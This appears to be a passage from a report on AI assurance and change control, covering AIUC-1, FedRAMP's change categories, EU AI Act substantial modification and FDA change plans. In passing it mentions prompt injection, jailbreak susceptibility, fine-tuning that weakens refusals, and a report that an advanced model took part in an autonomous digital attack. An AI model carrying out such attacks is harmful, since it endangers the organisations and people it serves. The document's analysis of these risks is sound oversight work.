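AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Zeltser also points out that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which accredited auditor to hire. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team helps applicants find and fix gaps before the audit, so AIUC may later test safeguards it advised on.

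AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. Credit rating agencies lacked this incentive because they did not insure the bonds they rated. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist says "leading insurers" are offering the cover, so other companies may carry much of the risk. AIUC would also pay nothing if a certified agent failed and its owner had not bought insurance.

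Some companies certified under AIUC-1 also help write it. ElevenLabs is a technical contributor, and Intercom describes itself as a founding technical contributor. These companies know how agents fail in practice, but they have an interest in requirements they already meet. The consortium behind the standard also includes security chiefs from large companies that buy AI agents, who have more reason to want strict tests.

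AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance and that certifications should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". That warning would apply to AIUC itself if AIUC-1 became the usual certificate for agents.

HITRUST also writes its own requirements, accredits the assessors and issues the certificates. It says this combination "uniquely positions" it to provide assurance about AI. Separate firms collect the evidence and HITRUST reviews the quality of their work, which should discourage careless assessments. HITRUST also cites the breach record of organisations that hold its other certificates. That record predates the AI certification, and organisations that seek a demanding certificate may already have been more careful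 than others.

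## How FedRAMP certification handles changes

HITRUST relies on certified organisations to recognise and report significant changes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, also relies on the provider's judgement. But its rules sort changes into categories, set deadlines for notice and give examples involving AI models.

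FedRAMP began in 2011 and assesses services that run on a provider's servers, such as the government version of ChatGPT. On 24 June 2026 it launched its Consolidated Rules, which replace much of its earlier guidance. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules become mandatory for all certified providers on 1 January 2027, although some requirements have a grace period after that.

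### Certification and permission to use

FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" rather than an "authorization". According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP changed the term to avoid confusion with an authorization to operate, which is an individual agency's decision to approve a service for its own use. A certified provider supplies evidence that many agencies can reuse, but each agency still decides whether the service suits its work.

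The certification class indicates how much assurance the service offers. Class A is a new entry level for providers that plan to move up. Classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels.

Providers can currently choose between two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, relies mainly on documented plans for meeting NIST's security controls, while the newer 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that a Class C provider must repeatedly validate each indicator with at least two automated methods. From January 2027, an independent assessor must also review every indicator at least once a year. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

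In its official definitions, FedRAMP (2026) describes itself as the final assessor, although an independent firm hired by the provider usually assesses the service first. FedRAMP acts for the agencies that use these services, so in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it resembles a second-party assessor. It therefore has more reason than a commercial certifier to care whether a service is secure. But the White House budget office has told it to speed up its processes, so it also has a reason to avoid slowing providers down.

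### Sorting a change

FedRAMP borrows NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), providers of Class B, C and D services must consider these questions in order:

1. Is the change significant? If not, the notification rules don't apply.
2. Is it likely to change the class of the whole service? If so, the provider needs a new assessment.
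3. Is it routine and recurring, like ordinary patching? If so, the provider can make it without notice. FedRAMP even advises against sending a formal notification.
4. Is it transformative, meaning that it introduces substantive potential security risks that someone must assess in depth? If so, the provider must give notice in advance.
5. If it is none of these, it is adaptive. The provider must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days after finishing the change.

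The *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, from the AI search company Perplexity, has changed class. FedRAMP's marketplace once listed it as Class B, with a status date of 1 February 2026. By the end of October it was Class C. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that it was the first service to reach Class C under the full 20x rules.

A transformative change requires four notices:

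| Deadline | What the provider must send |
|---|---|
| At least 30 business days before starting | Initial plans and a summary of likely security effects |
| At least 10 business days before starting | Final plans |
| Within 5 business days after finishing | Updates to the earlier information |
| Within 5 business days after verification | Any new risks or vulnerabilities, and the security assessment report if there is one |

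Agencies therefore have about six weeks to prepare. The provider doesn't need their approval or FedRAMP's, unless FedRAMP has made approval a condition of a corrective action plan or another agreement. In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change first and send the notices afterwards.

FedRAMP says providers "should" engage an outside assessor before a transformative change if the change needs human validation, but does not require this. It also advises limiting the review to the security decisions that need such validation. A provider could therefore launch a transformative change that no outside assessor examines until the next annual assessment.

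Each notice must explain why the provider chose that category, include a copy of its impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. If the provider decides that a change needs no notice, it must keep a record of how it reached that decision, but has to show the record to FedRAMP only on request. If a provider wrongly classified a change as routine, its customers might never find out.

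### The AI examples

FedRAMP gives examples of each category, and two of them concern AI. "Adding models to existing approved AI services" is adaptive if it does not expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability is transformative if it affects federal data differently from existing capabilities, such as by training on that data or integrating a new third-party service.

In both examples, when the provider notifies the agency depends on what happens to the agency's data. The provider gives notice in advance if the agency's documents would go to a new company or end up in a model's weights, but can notify the agency afterwards if the documents stay on the same servers and a different model reads them.

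Most providers would probably treat replacing a model as adaptive, like adding one, because FedRAMP's adaptive list also includes replacing one component with a similar one. An agency might still regard the removal of the old model as a bigger change, since FedRAMP refers to "adding" models. A provider that updates its models every few weeks might classify a small update as routine, because FedRAMP counts normal improvements to code in a regular development cycle as routine. A provider that thinks a new model introduces substantive security risks should classify it as transformative, even if the example suggests otherwise.

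### ChatGPT for federal agencies

The AI services that FedRAMP lists as certified include OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform, a Class C service that qualified through the 20x pilot. OpenAI (2026) announced the certification in April, when the most powerful models available to agencies included GPT-5.5, and said it would add features through the change notification process.

The certified service is narrower than the commercial one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version supports only chat, and its search uses stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. API requests must go to a separate government address. OpenAI does not train its models on customers' data, which rules out one of FedRAMP's examples of a transformative change.

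OpenAI controls the version of its software more strictly than the version of its models. Agencies that use its command-line coding tool must install exactly version 0.143.0-alpha.38, with a configuration file that they may not modify. But the API offers the latest family of models, adds new snapshots as OpenAI releases them and does not offer "legacy" models. An agency that has tested one model might therefore be unable to keep using it.

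In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available through the certified service. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that this was weeks after one of the advanced models was involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. The attack does not show that the model was easier to jailbreak or more vulnerable to prompt injection, but an agency might reasonably have wanted time to consider it before its staff began using the model. A provider that classifies a new model as an adaptive change does not have to give its customers that time. The June 2026 version of the change rules was still optional for services that already held a certification.

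Perplexity's case is more complicated because it uses several companies' models. CIOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* lists Perplexity's own Sonar models, GPT, Claude and Gemini as part of its government product. Adding a newer model from a company that already handled federal data would probably be an adaptive change. Sending that data to a new supplier would probably be transformative. Since November, FedRAMP's marketplace has had a tab that shows buyers which third-party resources are within a service's assessed scope and which of those have their own certification (FedRAMP 2026, changelog).

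### Which changes need advance notice

Suppose a company sold an assistant like the bank's to a federal agency that makes loans, and the service had a Class C certification. The company would probably classify the four changes as follows:

| Change | Likely category | Must the agency hear beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the agency's conversations | Transformative | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on data from elsewhere | Adaptive | No |
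| A new underlying model on the same servers | Adaptive | No |
| A new underlying model from a supplier that would newly receive federal data | Transformative | Yes |
| Access to the agency's incoming email | Transformative, if it affects federal data in a new way | Yes |
| Use of the same assistant to assess loan applications | None, because the company has changed nothing | No |

The first two rows show a weakness in classifying changes by whose data they involve. Training on the agency's conversations might expose confidential information, so advance notice makes sense. But Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless public data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The agency would face that risk whoever owned the data, but it would hear about the fine-tuning only afterwards if the data weren't its own.

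FedRAMP's categories handle the addition of email access best, because the agency would have six weeks to decide whether to accept the risk of prompt injection. But if the certified service already included an email connector that was off by default, the agency could switch it on without any change by the company, and would then have to assess the risk itself.

The agency would also be responsible for deciding whether the assistant was suitable for assessing loan applications. Its existing authorization to operate might cover only questions from the public. If loan files required more protection than a Class C service offers, the company would need a new assessment to move up to Class D. Otherwise the agency could start using the assistant for loan applications without new work by FedRAMP or the assessor.

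### Why FedRAMP stopped asking for permission

Before these rules, providers had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. FedRAMP says the old process made companies ask the government for permission to improve their own products. *Delivering Significant Change* (FedRAMP, 2026) argues that this was one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP wants the new process to give agencies the latest capabilities "without undue delay".

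The argument is persuasive for security fixes. FedRAMP treats an ordinary patch as routine, so the provider can install it immediately and keep its certification, whereas the EU's Common Criteria rules can leave a repaired product temporarily uncertified. A six-week wait would give attackers six more weeks to exploit the flaw. Agencies also benefit if they have fewer notices about trivial updates to read.

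The argument is weaker for a new model, which may fix some problems and introduce others. A provider could switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak, as Fable 5.1 was in Franco's tests, without moving any data or changing its servers, access controls or encryption. Its infrastructure would still pass the same checks.

FedRAMP expects providers to verify existing functionality and secure configuration after an adaptive change. If the change replaces a model, these checks should show whether the new model works and whether the right people have access to it, but they do not necessarily include testing it against attacks. The notice of the change must summarise any new risks the provider has identified. A provider that had not tested the new model against prompt injection could truthfully report that it had identified no new risks.

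Two weeks' delay may not matter much if the provider has tested the model thoroughly. Providers also tend to announce new models publicly, so agencies may hear about them well before the formal notice. But an agency has no right to see attack results for the new model before its staff start using it. It could ask for this right in its contract, or keep the assistant away from sensitive data until it has run its own tests. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, whether a change counts as a "substantial modification" depends on whether it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.

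### The controls behind Rev5

Rev5 providers have to meet controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue behind NIST's low, moderate and high baselines. FedRAMP publishes its own lists of which controls are required. The Class B list has 155 controls and enhancements, ranging from multi-factor authentication and penetration testing to emergency lighting, and none is specifically about AI models (FedRAMP, 2026). A penetration tester could try prompt injection, but could also spend the whole test on the servers and login system.

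One control on the list, CM-4, requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked this control to its rule on classifying changes. How much the analysis reveals about a new model therefore depends partly on how providers interpret CM-4.

NIST's overlays for AI could make that interpretation stricter. In a January outline of the first overlay, NIST (2026) warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and expands the CM-4 analysis to include that behaviour. RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, lets organisations choose how often to scan. NIST proposes scanning when the system is first deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The outline would also add threat modelling by developers, which the moderate baseline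 does not require.

These proposals have limited force for now. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. NIST plans to cover generative AI and agents, which are closer to the bank's assistant, in separate volumes. The outline also lets organisations tailor the controls and apply them as needed, so even a finished overlay would not bind FedRAMP providers unless FedRAMP or an agency required it.

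NIST had planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume for public comment by the end of June 2026. In late October, NIST's page for the project (formerly COSAiS, now COSIS) still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. By then FedRAMP may have stopped accepting new Rev5 applications, and new providers will be working towards Key Security Indicators instead of the controls that NIST's overlays are being written for.

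## Conformity assessment and substantial modification under the EU AI Act

FedRAMP's rules determine when a provider must tell its customers about a change. The EU AI Act goes further by treating some changed systems as new ones that need their own assessment, and the company that made the change can become responsible for the whole system.

The Act's rules on conformity assessment and substantial modification apply only to high-risk systems, which are classified by their use. One group is AI that is itself a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. The other is systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

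The bank's assistant is not high-risk while it answers questions about fees. The bank could fine-tune it, replace its model or even let it move customers' money without a conformity assessment under the Act. The assistant would become high-risk if the bank used it to assess whether individuals are creditworthy.

### From a technical assessment to a CE mark

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Like EN 304 223, it sets no pass mark. The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its security measures must address data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The general duty to resist outsiders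 also covers prompt injection, although the article does not name it.

The duty to demonstrate all this falls on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The provider has to:

1. set up a quality management system and write technical documentation that covers the design, data, tests and any planned changes
2. complete the conformity assessment
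3. sign an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance, and keep the declaration for ten years
4. add the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, register the system in an EU database.

The type of system determines who assesses it. A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has approved for this work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
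|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under EU safety law | Whoever that product's own law requires, often a notified body |

A CE mark on a loan or recruitment system is therefore what ISO/IEC calls a first-party declaration, and no outsider has to have examined the system. It still carries more legal weight than a company's statement that it follows a voluntary baseline. Authorities can demand the documentation behind it, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

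A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III uses and five for regulated products. The body can extend it after a re-assessment, or suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer complies. The provider of a certified biometric system must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

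A provider that assessed its own system also decides whether a modification requires a new assessment. Its quality management system must include a procedure for managing modifications, but the provider has a financial interest in the decision because it would pay for the new assessment. An authority can disagree later if it finds out about the change.

### The missing cybersecurity standard

A provider may demonstrate compliance with Article 15 in any way that works, but the Act offers some ways to make this easier. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform. Article 42 extends a similar presumption to a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme. If the evaluation for that certificate did not cover data poisoning, the provider would still have to address that part of Article 15 separately.

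The third way is a 2026 addition to Article 42. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets that law's conditions. The recitals limit this to the requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that standard to 18 November 2026, so this route is also at an early stage. This route would probably not help the bank, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies place on the market, and the bank runs its assistant itself.

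Providers cannot yet use a harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management, so conforming to it creates no presumption that a system resists attack.

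The cybersecurity standard exists as a draft, prEN 18282. The German standards body DIN lists a public enquiry that ran until 15 July 2026, and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a final version since. According to a summary on StandICT.eu, the draft covers the same kinds of attack as Article 15 and gives objective criteria for deciding on security measures. DIN's project description limits the draft to security problems specific to AI, so a provider would need other evidence that its servers and login systems are secure.

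To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry had a positive outcome. They then address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, providers could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with known, unresolved objections.

The delay also affects who can assess a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the amended AI Act allows this only if the standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without a cybersecurity standard or specification, the manufacturer cannot assess its own product under those laws.

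### Dates and older systems

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A supplier that advertises an "AI Act compliant" recruiting tool today can only mean that it has prepared for these rules.

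The rules apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly, which the Act's recitals treat as equivalent to a substantial modification. A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

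If the bank launched its loan assistant in November 2027, it could avoid the assessment as long as it made no significant change. It would then have a reason to keep an old model even if a new one resisted attacks better, or to describe the new one as a minor update.

### When a change is substantial

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets both of these conditions:

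- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the organisation that already uses it. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The US takes a similar approach in its change plans for medical AI.

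CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines how these rules might work in practice. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series, though the author, Daniel Schnurr, takes sole responsibility for the paper. He wants the definition of substantial modification to exclude routine updates, which would suit those companies, but he also explains how successive small updates could undermine the rules.

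The definition makes the initial assessment very important, and CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to write it. A provider could state that it "may replace the underlying model from time to time" and later argue that it had foreseen every replacement. But nobody could have tested a model that did not exist at the time of the assessment. A more convincing plan would specify the tests for any new model, the results it must achieve and what the provider will do if it fails. CERRE says changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which supports this stricter reading.

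The word "affects" also needs interpretation. A new model that makes a system more accurate could be said to affect compliance, since accuracy is one of the requirements, but providers would have to reassess constantly if every improvement counted. If only proven breaches counted, a provider that ran no tests would never find a substantial modification. CERRE suggests asking whether a change creates new or greater risks, or significantly affects properties such as bias and robustness, though a provider would still have to test the system to find out.

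CERRE cites the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer that needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This is sensible for a machine with a new motor, but it is much harder to say which aspects of a model are unaffected by a change to its weights.

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only whether a system is high-risk and leaves providers' obligations to later guidelines. Even final guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice, which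 has final authority to interpret the Act.

CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and that they distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and the people who oversee it. As a possible backstop, it also suggests periodically checking whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The EU's Common Criteria rules already recognise that minor changes can accumulate in this way.

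### The recruiting tool

CERRE's main example is a tool that a retailer buys to screen job applications. The vendor's conformity assessment covered ranking outside candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

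CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves their status largely open.

The retailer uses the unchanged tool to fill all its vacancies, including those for accountants and managers. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider describes, including its context and conditions. If the vendor's instructions specify entry-level retail jobs, the retailer has gone beyond that purpose. CERRE says that moving from one Annex III use to another can be presumed to be a substantial modification, but that expanding within a single use is less clear. The case for a new assessment is fairly strong here, because a tool that ranks shelf stackers well may never have been tested on accountants.

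**Retraining on recent applications.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. This is the easiest change for a vendor to plan in advance. But the retrained model may treat demographic groups differently, so a useful plan would include a limit. Suppose the vendor had allowed a gap of at most five percentage points between the shares of men and women shortlisted, other things being equal. A retrained model with an eight-point gap would fall outside the plan, even though the retraining was expected. The retailer would have to measure the gap to know whether the model was still within the limit.

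A retailer's HR department might change the scoring weights in a vendor's hiring tool and lower the score that candidates need for the shortlist. The vendor evidently foresaw such changes, because its own configuration screen allows them, but it may not have assessed every combination of settings. If it tested only the default weights, the retailer could be using the tool at settings where nobody has measured its accuracy and fairness, even though the retailer changed no code. A vendor could prevent this by testing the extremes and blocking settings outside the tested range.

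If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and this significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy, CERRE says that whether the change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. If it did not, the change looks substantial, since it affects a property that Article 15 regulates. The vendor remains the provider and would have to carry out the new assessment, but it would also decide whether the change was substantial. The retailer might notice only that its shortlists had changed.

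Vendors often try a new model on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. CERRE notes that the Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a vendor sent a tenth of real applications to the new model, an authority might treat this as a trial or as a modified system already in use. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under conditions such as a testing plan and informed consent.

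### Four systems in one hospital

The recruiting examples all involve a change to the system whose behaviour is in question. CERRE's hospital example concerns systems that get worse although nobody has touched them. Four vendors supply separate high-risk systems, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B recommends doses of anaesthetic, with more caution for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
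- System C warns staff if a patient deteriorates after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds, using C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their systems with the scores System A produced before the update.

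An update that makes A more accurate can make the whole pathway more dangerous. Suppose C treats a patient as high-risk if A's score is above 15%. Before the update, A gave an elderly patient 18%. Now it gives the same patient 13%, which is closer to the truth, so C moves the patient to the group with looser alarm thresholds. C's vendor chose those thresholds for patients who scored below 15% before the update, so C may now warn staff too late. B may also become less cautious with the patient, and D could release a bed too early.

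Article 3(23)'s definition of substantial modification does not fit this case well, because A's vendor made a planned change and the other vendors made none. An authority could argue that the four systems form a larger one for which the hospital is responsible, but CERRE finds it unclear where in that larger system the modification would be. Providers must monitor their systems after release, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. This monitoring should eventually reveal C's late warnings, but only after C has been used on real patients with the wrong thresholds.

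Advance notice would protect better, but CERRE finds that the Act barely addresses how companies should tell each other about modifications. The vendors of B and C could contractually require A's vendor to notify them before an update, and rerun their own tests before the hospital installed it. The bank has a similar problem if it buys a filter from one company and a model from another, since a filter tuned to the old model's outputs may miss what the new model produces.

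### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 makes a distributor, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification after which the system remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer that added video analysis would probably become a provider because of its modification. It would then have to carry out the conformity assessment itself, which it had bought the tool partly to avoid.

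The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. In 2026, the European Union specified that this help must include, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can now be fined for failing to provide it.

A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so suppliers of general-purpose assistants have good reason to put such a clause in their terms. A separate rule requires companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. CERRE notes that this rule has no matching exception, so it is unclear whether a supplier that prohibited high-risk use still owes its customer some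 help.

This written agreement matters more to the bank than any help after the event. If the bank used the assistant to assess loans, it would need to know when the supplier replaced the model, which attacks the supplier had tested and how long the old version would remain available. Without notice, the bank could be running a substantially modified system under a declaration of conformity that described the previous version.

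### General-purpose systems have no starting point

The test for substantial modification compares a system with the one that the provider or notified body originally assessed. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no such assessment because its maker has not declared a high-risk purpose. It therefore has no approved purpose to depart from and no set of planned changes. The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but these do not include a conformity assessment or a CE mark.

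A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a chatbot clearly becomes a provider, because it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. CERRE describes a harder case, in which a company gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills. The assistant's purpose may gradually shift towards recruitment without anyone deciding to change it. Treating a few such requests as a change of purpose would make many ordinary employers providers of high-risk systems, but ignoring all such requests would let an employer avoid the rules by leaving its staff to use the assistant informally.

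AI agents make the problem worse, because an agent with access to a company's files and software might start sorting job candidates as one step in a larger task. CERRE doubts that Article 25 suits systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The bank could reduce this uncertainty by blocking its assistant from all but approved tasks, which would also limit what an attacker could make it do.

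A company that modifies a general-purpose model, rather than a system built on one, can also become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

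Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the bank fine-tunes all the weights, N stays the same and only D matters. Suppose the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the bank makes three passes through a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That is 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the original compute. The bank would have to do about 1,700 times as much training to reach one third.

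The compute threshold may be a reasonable way to identify companies that have in effect made a new model, but it is a poor guide to security. Qi and colleagues severely damaged a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. A bank's fine-tuning could also fall well below the threshold and still be a substantial modification of a high-risk loan system, because the test for substantial modification depends on the system's compliance and purpose rather than on compute.

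### The Cyber Resilience Act's test for updates

The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does, but the Commission has already explained how to apply the Cyber Resilience Act's definition to software. The Commission announced the final guidance, which includes 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance is not binding, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

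The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the guidance takes into account that developers update software continuously. Under the guidance, they should consider whether an update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. CERRE, drawing on the earlier draft, adds that they should also consider whether the update changes the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified. Linklaters, also writing about the draft, says that whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the product's manufacturer, much as under Article 25 of the AI Act.

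The law's recitals (European Union, 2024) give the example of an application that gains a new input element, which widens the attack surface and requires the manufacturer to check what users enter. A manufacturer that bundles the new feature with a security update must still consider whether the feature is a substantial modification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the final guidance, even a security update can sometimes be a substantial modification.

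These questions would be useful for the bank's loan assistant even if the Cyber Resilience Act did not cover it. Connecting the assistant to incoming email would create a new attack scenario, and fine-tuning it on past conversations could create another, data poisoning.

Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify. The attacker has the same inputs as before, so the bank would have to find out whether familiar attacks had become more likely to succeed. Franco's tests suggest that this can happen even between successive models from one company. The bank could not learn this from release notes or a list of changed components, so it would have to attack both models with the same methods and also try new attacks on the replacement.

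CERRE recommends that the AI Act's guidelines borrow this method but not necessarily its thresholds, because the Act also protects people from harms that involve no attacker. A new model might resist every injected prompt and still reject loan applicants unfairly. Answering the cybersecurity questions would not reveal this, so the bank would also need to compare the two models' decisions on the same applications.

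## How the FDA authorises changes to medical AI in advance

The EU AI Act exempts changes to a learning system from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance, and most providers assess their own systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also lets manufacturers plan changes in advance, but FDA staff must review the plan first. Once the FDA has authorised a device with a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

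### Section 515C

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section's current text applies to devices in general and does not mention AI.

It covers two routes to market. For premarket approval, the stricter route, the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The FDA also accepts plans through De Novo classification, a third route for new kinds of device that have no predicate.

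A 510(k) device must be safe and effective without the planned changes and must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after they are made. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, and may require the manufacturer to notify the agency or users if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

Section 515C also limits how far small changes can add up across products. A company that uses a rival's device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, not one the rival later changed under its plan.

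### The three parts of a plan

The FDA describes what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and that version is current. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which it can test. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
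- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, which are the results that the modified device must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against small losses adding up over several updates.

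If an update misses an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer probably needs a new authorisation, even though the plan listed the retraining.

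An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. None of the voluntary certificates in earlier sections gives the certifier comparable powers.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imvaria developed a second version under a change plan.

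Imvaria kept the original model and added a second one, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. The software combines the two models' results. If the extra information is missing, it uses the original model alone.

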